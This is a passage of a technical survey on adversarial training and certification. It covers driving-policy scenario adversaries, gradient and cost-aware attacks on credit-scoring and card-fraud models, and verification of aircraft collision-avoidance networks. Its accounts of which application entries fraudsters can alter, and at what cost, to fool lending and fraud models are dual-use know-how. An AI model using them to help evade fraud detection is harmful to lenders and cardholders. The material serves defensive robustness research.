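These figures hold only if the risk stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The school-bus recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. Miles driven before August could not have revealed a fault introduced in a later release. The kind of road matters too, because the human death rate covers the whole country, while a taxi fleet drives mostly in cities.

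Long experience on one route is no guarantee either. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

### Training against dangerous traffic

Developers can search for dangerous situations in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road. In this form of adversarial training, the adversary controls other road users. It might make a nearby car cut in or brake suddenly, and the driving policy, the program that chooses the car's steering and acceleration, learns to cope. The policy earns reward for completing its route and loses reward for crashing. The objective is

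maximise over θ: min over ψ of the average of J(θ, s′)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, ψ for the adversary's weights, s′ for a traffic scene that the adversary has altered, and J for the policy's total reward. This is the min-max objective from image classification, with reward replacing loss and the movements of other vehicles replacing pixel changes.

An adversary that only tries to cause crashes will often create situations that no driver could escape. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on these makes a policy too cautious. If braking, swerving and continuing all end in the same crash, they earn the same penalty, so the policy learns nothing about which is best, but it can still learn to avoid the places where such crashes happen.

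Suppose a policy earns 10 points for crossing a junction safely, loses 100 for a crash and gets 0 for refusing to enter. If a share q of the simulated crossings ends in an unavoidable crash, entering earns 10(1 − q) − 100q points on average. This is negative when q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so the policy then scores best by never entering the junction, although unavoidable crashes may be far rarer on a real road.

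Mei and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to create situations that are dangerous but solvable:

1. The adversary proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle in a recorded traffic scene.
2. A rule-based expert driver, which knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, drives through each version. A version counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of its route.
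3. The team pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and adjusts the adversary to make the solvable ones more likely. If every path is unsolvable, it favours those on which the expert gets further.
4. During training, a separate network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene. The policy then practises more often on scenes where it will probably fail.

The fourth step avoids running a full simulation of every scene after each update. The network's inputs include the policy's actions in a fixed set of test situations, some ordinary and some close to a collision. As the policy improves, these actions change, and so does the choice of scenes.

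The method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods it was compared with. It also reduced collisions and raised route completion in both ordinary and adversarial traffic. The improvement in ordinary traffic is important because a policy that avoided crashes by staying still would complete fewer routes.

The test for solvability is imperfect. A better driver might escape a situation that the expert cannot. The expert can also brake for a car hidden behind a lorry because it has advance information that the car will pull out, which a real driver would not have. Some situations that count as solvable may therefore teach excessive caution.

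Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, focused on finding a wider variety of dangers. Their system, SCENGE, gives a language model a description of an ordinary scene, along with traffic rules, driving-test questions and common patterns of events before crashes. The language model generates a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. SCENGE then adjusts the paths of nearby vehicles so that they block the driverless car's view or leave it less room to escape.

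SCENGE caused collisions in 82.0% of tests on three driving policies. The 31.96% improvement that Liu and colleagues report is the difference, in percentage points, between that rate and the average for five earlier methods. The best of the five caused collisions in 75.1% of tests, so SCENGE beat it by only about seven points.

An adversary that causes many collisions does not necessarily produce good training scenarios. SCENGE keeps the vehicles' movements smooth enough to be physically realistic, but those movements can still leave the other car unable to avoid a crash. Liu and colleagues report that training on their scenarios made driving policies more robust, including in tests on recorded real-world data. They also used real vehicles and a survey of drivers to check that the scenarios were plausible. These checks support the scenarios' realism, but they do not measure how often a trained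 car would crash on public roads.

### From the simulator to the road

A gain in simulation carries over to real roads only if the simulator reproduces what makes the real situation difficult. The policy in the experiment by Mei and colleagues receives the positions and movements of nearby vehicles directly, so it never has to use sensor data to distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle. Such training could improve a car's response to a pedestrian it has identified, but it would not reveal the changing labels that preceded the Tempe crash. The simulated road users also have to behave realistically. In SCENGE's final tests, the adjusted vehicles follow fixed paths, whereas a human driver might brake or make room.

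Test coverage is a separate problem. SCENGE's 800 test scenarios vary eight basic situations, such as changing lanes, turning left across traffic and meeting a car that runs a red light. None of the eight is a freeway closure or a police roadblock, so a policy could learn to handle all of them and still drive between the cones. Searching for longer would not help, because an adversary that controls only vehicles cannot create that situation.

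A language model could suggest situations that engineers had overlooked, but some failures happen in situations the company already knew about. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not account for such crossings. Waymo knew about the problem with closed lanes by April, issued a fix in June and had more incidents in October. Finding a failure is useful only if the correction also works in similar situations that the engineers did not test.

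Developers could check whether adversarial training reduces failures in real incidents by keeping some of those incidents out of training and replaying their sensor data through the finished system. Fewer failures on those incidents, without more unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic, would be better evidence than a lower collision rate against the adversary used in training. The test would still cover only the kinds of incident that someone had already recorded.

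## Loans and card fraud: adversarial training on financial records

Unlike a driverless car, which interprets raw sensor data, a credit model uses a record, a row of named entries such as income, loan amount, type of card and number of missed payments. Some of these entries come from the part of a form that the applicant fills in. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use records like these and explains why the limits researchers place on pixel changes make little sense for them.

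Unlike the pixels of a photograph, the entries in a financial record have different meanings, which limit how an attacker can change them. An applicant can overstate income but cannot edit a credit bureau's list of missed payments. Some entries allow only certain values, so a payment card can be a Visa or a Mastercard but not a mix of the two. Others depend on each other, so changing only one produces a record that a simple check would reject.

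The monthly instalment on a loan is an example. If r is the monthly interest rate and n the number of months, then

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is invalid, because the correct instalment is now $298.93. The lender's software could reject the record before the model scored it. Real records follow the instalment formula. For example, one Lending Club loan in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, was for $8,850 over 36 months at 6.62% a year. Its recorded instalment is $271.73, which matches the formula.

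Adversarial training also depends on the right answer staying the same after a record is changed. This holds when an applicant lies about income, because the true income and the risk of default have not changed. It may not hold when the applicant asks for a smaller loan, which is easier to repay, so a model that rejects the larger loan and accepts the smaller one may be right both times. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one entry differs, but the lender would have good reason to change its decision.

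### Training against dishonest loan applicants

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (September 2026), Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues tested adversarial training on 396,030 loans from Lending Club, an American company that connected borrowers with investors online. To predict which borrowers would default, they trained a logistic regression (a linear model), an ordinary neural network, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) adapted to tables.

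The attacks could change only entries that the researchers thought an applicant could influence. These were annual income, the ratio of debt payments to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of the credit limit in use, the purpose of the loan and the zip code. The researchers rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1, then used four attacks:

1. The fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.1.
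2. Projected gradient descent, with the same budget and 40 steps.
3. DeepFool, which treats the model as linear near the record and looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. It has no fixed budget.
4. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some numbers to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. It does not use the gradient.

The first three attacks changed only the four numerical entries. For each attack, the researchers trained a version of every model on 80% unaltered and 20% altered records. They also trained a version on a mixture of attacks.

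They scored the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan as safer than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Transformer's training | Unaltered records | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
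| Projected gradient descent | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

*ROC AUC on Lending Club data, averaged over five splits of the data.*

Training on one gradient-based attack helped against the others but not against salt-and-pepper noise, where none of the three versions trained this way scored above the ordinary model's 0.864. Training on the noise did not help against the gradient-based attacks. The mixed version scored within 0.004 of the best in every column and had the highest score against DeepFool.

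Mixed training was also the most balanced choice for the ordinary neural network, although it gave less protection against projected gradient descent, scoring 0.915 compared with 0.959 for the version trained on that attack alone. Logistic regression gained less from mixed training. Its mixed version scored 0.858 on salt-and-pepper noise, just below the undefended model's 0.861.

The researchers repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, a similar company, with about 3,900 loans in each test instead of 62,600. The same pattern of transfer appeared, but this time the transformer gained little and the ordinary neural network gained the most. Projected gradient descent lowered the undefended network's score from 0.698 to 0.587, and training on the attack raised it to 0.822.

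### Why the models scored higher under attack

The transformer trained with the fast gradient sign method scored 0.980 on altered records and 0.901 on unaltered ones. This result needs explaining, because an attack should make the task harder.

The gradient-based attacks altered defaulters' records to make them look like those of good borrowers, and seem to have left the good borrowers' records alone. The undefended transformer, for example, classified 84.0% of good loans correctly both with and without these attacks. So in training, every record altered this way belonged to a defaulter. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to recognise a shift of fixed size, which makes the altered defaulters easier to pick out.

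The trained transformer caught 94.4% of the defaulters with altered records but only 68.4% of those with unaltered ones, so defaulters were less likely to be caught if they told the truth. An attacker who could test the model would soon notice this and stop making that change. The model has also learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of default, so it might wrongly flag people who exaggerate their income but go on to repay their loans.

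The logistic regression results suggest that the attacks were not adapted to the defence. An attack designed against a linear model moves each entry in the direction that lowers the predicted risk of default, so it cannot raise that risk. But the logistic regression trained on the fast gradient sign method caught 86.8% of altered defaulters and only 71.0% of unaltered ones, so the alteration raised the predicted risk for many of them. Unless the attack malfunctioned, the alterations must have been designed against a different model, presumably the undefended one. The high scores would then show resistance to attackers who do not know about the defence, but would be weak evidence of resistance to attackers who do.

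DeepFool gives less inflated results. Training on it raised the transformer's score against the same attack from 0.856 to 0.907. Niewzwaag and colleagues think this reflects a real improvement in the decision boundary, because DeepFool doesn't shift records by a fixed amount that the model could learn to recognise. But the same model scored slightly lower, 0.903, on unaltered records, so the doubt about adaptation applies here too.

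Niewzwaag and colleagues also found that adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered records. Training on examples made with the fast gradient sign method raised the transformer's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, but mainly because the model predicted fewer defaults. Among the 62,600 test loans, it wrongly flagged about 2,300 fewer good borrowers but missed about 900 more defaulters. A lender could get much the same result by raising the score at which it rejects an application. The model also became slightly worse at ranking borrowers, with its ranking score falling from 0.905 to 0.901.

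### A baseline that looks too good

The undefended score of 0.905 is surprisingly high. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) lists published scores for traditional credit models that range from 0.50 to 0.79. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) tested two simple models on another set of Lending Club loans after removing information that a lender could not have had when the application arrived. The models scored 0.69 and 0.70.

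Niewzwaag and colleagues gave their models the interest rate and Lending Club's own risk grade. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) leaves both out because they already reflect the lender's judgement of the borrower. Including them also makes the attack less realistic. A false income might have given the applicant a better grade and a lower rate, but the attacks changed the income and left the grade and rate unchanged.

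The grade and rate probably don't explain the whole gap, since they reflect only what Lending Club knew when it made the loan. Another entry may reveal the outcome, which is a common problem in public credit data. In one set of American small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found a default rate of 3.6% when the recorded term was a multiple of 12 months and 87.7% when it was not. The recorded term apparently depended on whether the borrower had kept paying. In records from Bondora, an online lender, 31 columns contained information from after the loan began. Checking the columns one at a time would have removed only one of them, and the other 30 together predicted defaults perfectly.

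If something similar happened in the Lending Club data, and the gradient-based attacks left the revealing entry unchanged, then changing income could lower the model's score only slightly. The experiment would then understate how easily applicants could fool a real model. The Prosper results fit this explanation. On the Prosper data, the ordinary neural network started with a more typical score of 0.698 and lost 0.11 under projected gradient descent, compared with 0.03 on the Lending Club data.

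### Filtering invalid records or preventing them

Niewzwaag and colleagues restricted which entries an attack could change, but let income and the debt-to-income ratio change separately, although a higher income should lower the ratio. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (August 2026) studied how much such rules matter. Like RobustBench for images, FraudBench uses a fixed set of data, models and attacks so that researchers can compare results.

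Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets. Lending Club contains 1.34 million loans, 20% of which ended in default. IEEE-CIS contains 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and Sparkov contains about 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent. The fourth, CCFD, contains real card payments, but its publishers transformed the entries to protect customers' privacy, so nobody can tell which altered records are valid. They drew a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which was about 26,800 loans for Lending Club.

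The main attack is a form of projected gradient descent with ten steps. Each entry can move by up to 0.1 standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues ran it under four protocols:

1. Under protocol A, the attack changes any entry within the budget and ignores whether the record is valid.
2. Protocol B uses the same altered records but discards the invalid ones at the end.
3. Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step. If the attack changes a loan's amount, for example, the software recalculates the instalment before the next step. It also turns a mixture of card types back into a single type.
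4. Protocol C2 adds a list of entries the attacker can influence and blocks changes to all others. A borrower can change the stated income or the loan amount, but not a credit bureau's records.

The researchers then counted the valid altered records that changed the model's decision.

| Dataset | Protocol B | Protocol C1 | Protocol C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
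| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

*Valid records that changed the decision of an undefended neural network, averaged over three runs.*

An attack that followed the rules from the start changed the Lending Club model's decision on about one loan in ten. With the same budget, an attack that ignored the rules nearly always broke one, so protocol B's filtering discarded almost everything it produced. A lender that relied on protocol B would therefore wrongly conclude that almost nobody could fool its model.

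On Lending Club data, C2 found more valid records than C1 although it allowed fewer changes. Only 73% of the decisions changed under C1 involved valid records, so the attack changed about 2,830 decisions in total, almost the same number as under C2. The model relied heavily on entries that borrowers control, so blocking changes to other entries seems not to have hindered the attack. It also prevented the remaining rule violations.

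On IEEE-CIS, blocking those entries reduced the count from 93.7 to 4.3. The model there relied more on information that the payment company holds and a thief cannot edit. Security can therefore depend on which entries a model uses and on how it was trained.

The count of 2,832 includes changed decisions in either direction, so it is not the number of bad borrowers who would get loans. Some of the changes may have made a good borrower look like a defaulter, which no applicant would want.

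### How much adversarial training helped on FraudBench

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare, because a model that labels every payment genuine would be 99.4% accurate on Sparkov. Zeng and colleagues used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. As a bank lowers the score at which it flags a payment, recall rises and precision usually falls. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall.

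Suppose a model ranks five payments by risk, and the two frauds come first and fourth. If the bank flags payments in that order, precision is 1/1 when it catches the first fraud and 2/4 when it catches the second. The average of the two, 0.75, is a common estimate of PR-AUC. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of frauds in the data, so the same score can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

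| Dataset | Random ranking | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, protocol C2 | Adversarially trained, protocol C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

*PR-AUC of a neural network, averaged over three runs.*

Adversarial training improved the score under attack on all three datasets. The gain on Lending Club was by far the clearest, since results there varied by less than 0.01 between runs. On IEEE-CIS the gain was 0.041, not much more than the usual variation between runs. The realistic attack had also done little harm there before adversarial training.

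On the Lending Club data, a random ranking would score about 0.20, so the undefended model was only moderately useful even before it was attacked. Under attack it did worse than random, which means it tended to rate defaulters as safer than good borrowers. Adversarial training brought the score back to about its original modest level.

The trained model's score under attack, 0.316, is also slightly higher than the undefended model's score on unaltered records. A successful attack should not improve a model's ranking. So either the trained model scores at least 0.316 on unaltered records, which would make it better than the undefended model with and without an attack, or the attack failed to find changes that hurt it. Zeng and colleagues give no scores for the trained models on unaltered records, so the defence's effect on performance in ordinary use is unknown.

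The training and the test also used the same attack and the same budget. A different attack might find weaknesses that this one missed, as AutoAttack did for many image models. In the credit-scoring experiments, training on gradient-based attacks gave no protection against cruder changes.

Zeng and colleagues tried two other defences. One replaced extreme values with less extreme ones before passing the data to the model. It did not help on any of the three datasets in the table and made results worse on two, probably because an attack that moves each entry by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely produces extreme values. The other defence averaged the neural network's output with those of two other models. It scored only 0.108 on Lending Club and did far worse than the undefended network on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

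Many banks use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the answers of many small decision trees. FraudBench has no adversarial training results for these models, and its main attack can't run on them because they have no usable gradient. Zeng and colleagues instead tested a popular version, XGBoost, with black-box attacks, but not under the realistic protocols. The results depended heavily on the attack. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under one attack and 0.002 under another.

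### What an attack costs in money

Both groups set ε to 0.1, but they measured it on different scales. Niewzwaag and colleagues used a tenth of an entry's range, so if incomes run from 0 to $250,000, an applicant can add $25,000 whatever their true income. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about $6,200 for incomes like those in the first study. Neither limit accounts for how hard or risky it would be for the applicant to lie. Overstating income by $25,000 is easy if nobody checks, while even $6,200 may be impossible to add if the lender asks for a tax return.

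A small budget can also exclude the most obvious attacks. Models usually store a category as a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. If FraudBench applies its budget directly to these values, the 1 can fall only to 0.9 and a 0 can rise only to 0.1. The repair step would then restore the original category every time. The simulated thief could therefore never switch to another type of card, although that may be easy in practice.

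Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, set the attacker's budget in dollars instead. On IEEE-CIS, their attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type, each at an estimated price. The attacker could turn nearly every test payment into a successful attack on one undefended neural network, and made an average profit of $125 per success. This differs from the 4.3 successes in FraudBench partly because the models and rules were different, but it shows how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker may change.

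Their method also accounts for the attacker's profit, which is the gain from the fraud minus the cost of the changes that disguise it. If a thief wants to make at least $100, a $2,000 purchase justifies spending up to $1,900 on those changes, while a $200 purchase justifies only $100. A defence that assumes the same attack budget for every payment may therefore protect small purchases well but large ones badly.

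Finding the best valid change can take thousands of queries to the model, which is too slow to repeat for every record during training. Kireev and colleagues therefore simplified the problem by temporarily allowing fractional categories and pricing each change at the lowest available rate, so that projected gradient descent could search quickly. The simplified search covers every real attack within the budget, along with some impossible ones. This makes the training cautious, but it can also reduce accuracy by defending against records that could never exist.

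The defence worked well when the attacker spent no more than the budget assumed in training. When the defender trained for a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker still made a large profit. On applications to Home Credit, a lender, training with a single budget barely helped against attackers who cared about profit, and in one case it increased their average profit. Training with a separate budget for each application worked better. One version cut the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

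Kireev and colleagues also tested the simplest defence, removing every entry the attacker could change. A model that ignores the card type cannot be fooled by a different card. On IEEE-CIS this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it beats 68.5%, and for one budget of $30 it did not. On Home Credit, the attacker could change 28 of the 33 entries, and removing them left the model only slightly better than guessing. A lender with data like this therefore has a much stronger reason to consider adversarial training.

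### How people commit fraud and how lenders check

The experiments make little use of records of real fraud. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate of $33.41 billion in worldwide card fraud losses in 2024, and purchases made without the physical card remain a problem. Thieves commonly buy stolen card details, try them on small purchases, and imitate the cardholder's device or location. Loan applicants may overstate their income, forge payslips, or apply under a stolen or invented identity. Someone using a stolen identity may not alter the credit history, because it is already good, and none of the attacks above covers that case.

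Lenders commonly check an applicant's stated income against payslips, tax records or bank statements, and they get credit histories directly from a bureau. Borrowers told Lending Club their annual income when they registered, according to the field descriptions reproduced in *Lending club*, an online analysis of the company's data. The company then recorded whether anyone had verified the figure. The $8,850 loan mentioned earlier, for example, is labelled "Source Verified".

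Such checks change which attacks are plausible. An applicant can add $25,000 to an unverified income by typing a different number, but would need a convincing forgery if the lender verified it. Niewzwaag and colleagues gave their models the verification status, but they acknowledge that their attacks do not fully reflect how lenders check applications. They recommend combining adversarial training with verification and consistency rules. When a lender can check an entry cheaply, verification is probably the better first step, because it works against any false value and does not make the model less accurate.

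Public loan data also hide some of the fraud a lender would want to study. The records of approved loans include any false incomes that got past Lending Club's checks, so the "unaltered" data are not entirely accurate. Rejected applicants are mostly missing from the experiments. *Lending Club Data Analysis* reports that their public file has only 9 columns, compared with 151 for approved loans. A model trained on approved loans may therefore learn little about the applications the earlier checks stopped.

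FraudBench also treats its data as static and splits them at random, so a model can train on loans made after the ones it is tested on. A real lender has to wait to see who repays, and borrowers' tactics may change in the meantime. Liashkov and colleagues measured the effect of waiting by replaying 19 credit datasets as streams of applications, with each outcome arriving after a delay. Gradient-boosted trees averaged a ROC AUC of 0.753 in the streams and 0.785 in a random split of the same records. When fewer than 100 outcomes were available, the average was 0.600. The applications arrived in random order, so these figures reflect the shortage of outcomes, not changes in borrowers' behaviour.

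One argument for adversarial training is that lenders can be slow to discover when applicants have fooled a model. On a three-year loan, many months may pass before the lender learns from missed payments that applicants have found a new trick, and it may keep approving similar applications until then. Adversarial training lets the lender prepare earlier by training the model on altered applications, made from old loans whose outcomes are already known. This works only for tricks that someone has thought to include in the threat model.

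## Aircraft: mathematical proof that an output cannot change

Even after every known attack on a model has failed, another might still work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute statements about neural networks. One benchmark has 60 problems, many with counterexamples that the designers made hard to find with projected gradient descent, the usual multi-step attack. A simple verifier that searched only with this attack found no counterexamples, while the competition's overall winner found 45.

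A robustness certificate proves that no change to a given input within the budget can alter the output. Much of the early work on such proofs used an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft.

### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a 2 GB table. The networks approximate that table in less than 3 MB, so they fit more easily on an aircraft's computer.

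The system takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which of the 45 networks to use, and the other five are that network's inputs. Each network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

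Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, even if there were no failures, this would show only that the system fails in fewer than about two encounters per million, and only if real encounters resemble the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out specific failures for every input in a stated range.

### How Reluplex checks a property

Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). If we knew which ReLUs were passing their input on, the network would be linear, and standard methods could check it quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

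Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear conditions. It looks for an input that breaks the property:

1. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the conditions for a violation, such as "the intruder is directly ahead" and "clear of conflict has the lowest score".
2. It looks for numbers that satisfy the linear conditions, temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input.
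3. It corrects these mismatches one at a time. If it has to correct the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one in which the ReLU passes its input on and one in which it outputs zero.
4. If it finds numbers that satisfy everything, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

The solver also keeps narrowing the range of values each ReLU can receive. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, this narrowing often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

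| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays below a set limit | Proof for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst-rated advisory | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict (two versions) | Proof for all 42 networks checked, in both versions |
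| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | Proof for the 1 network checked |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network checked |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the next is weak left or clear of conflict | Counterexample for the 1 network checked |

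*Selected results from Katz and colleagues.*

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining the network. A verifier can therefore supply hard cases for adversarial training, including some that an ordinary attack would miss.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to five individual inputs could alter the advisory. For one input, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each value could alter it, but a change within 0.05 could. For another, they proved that even changes of up to 0.1 could not alter the advisory. That proof took about four hours, while a proof for changes of up to 0.01 to the same input took six seconds.

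### Interval bounds on a tiny network

A cheaper way to get a certificate is to calculate a range that must contain each number in the network. Consider a network with two inputs and the score

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where a positive score means "turn". If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Now suppose each input can change by up to ε = 0.1.

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
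2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The score stays positive, so this input has a certificate at ε = 0.1.

At ε = 0.3, the sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the difference between −0.1 and 1.1. The second ReLU turns negative values into zero, so its output lies between 0 and 1.1. The lower bound on the score is now 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the method gives no certificate, even though no attack can succeed. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest sum, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the largest difference, which requires x₁ = 1.3, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

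Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs on and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The score is positive in both cases, so the input has a certificate at ε = 0.3.

The best current verifiers combine bounds and splitting in this way. Their bounds are usually tighter than plain intervals because the verifiers track how each value depends on the inputs, which lets terms like x₁ cancel.

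### What verifiers can handle now

In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including every case on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many of the problems in about two seconds, whereas Reluplex had taken more than two and a half hours on average for each of its 41 proofs of the first property in the table. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement.

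| Networks | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimates of remaining life for aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| German traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

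*Results for α,β-CROWN on selected benchmarks.*

The aircraft-parts networks come from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker. They use sensor readings to estimate how long a component will last, and are closer to a product than most of the other benchmarks. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems.

The result for the large ImageNet network is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the 18 problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. No verifier proved any traffic-sign image robust, even with the smallest limit on pixel changes. The traffic-sign networks are unusual because nearly all their weights are +1 or −1, but the result shows that a proof for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs does not guarantee one for a network that processes camera images.

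α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This figure doesn't measure the share of real inputs that would get a certificate, because the designers chose problems that verifiers had some chance of solving within the time limit and removed the easy ones from some benchmarks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for large networks without analysing their internal calculations. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method with Gaussian noise.

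Suppose there are two classes, and a noisy copy of the input gets the label "stop sign" with probability p > ½. An attacker wants to move the input far enough that most copies no longer get that label. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. Only the noise in that direction matters, and it has standard deviation σ. For a share p of the copies to fall on the correct side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

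If the attacker moves the input a distance r towards the boundary, the share of correct copies falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other boundary with the same p would lose votes faster. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is therefore safe whatever the network's internal structure.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. An attacker who moves the input by 0.5 can reduce the share of correct copies from 99% to about 91%, so the majority vote stays the same.

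In practice nobody knows p exactly. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.976, which reduces the radius to about 0.99. This is why certificates from smoothing come with a stated probability. More copies give a tighter estimate, but the network has to run once for each copy, which could take too long for an aircraft that has to react within seconds.

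Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that it classified 49% of the test images correctly and had a certificate at that radius for each of them. The radius limits only the overall size of the change, so an attacker could stay within it while changing one pixel value by half its range. But changing all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture by 4/255, as the image leaderboard allows, would make an overall change of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius.

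### How adversarial training can enlarge certified radii

The radius grows with p, so a developer can enlarge it by training the network to classify noisy copies more reliably. Adversarial training does this by searching for small changes to an image that make the network most likely to mislabel its noisy copies, then training on those copies with the correct label. If this raises p from 0.99 to 0.999 near an input, the radius at σ = 0.5 grows from 1.16 to 1.55. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a 2019 method that added adversarial training to smoothing achieved the best certified radii of its time.

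Adversarial training can also help with interval bounds. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks uses image classifiers whose training combined the loss on attacked images with the worst loss that interval bounds allow. This favors networks that resist attacks and have bounds tight enough for a verifier to prove it. Ladner and colleagues describe the results as state of the art.

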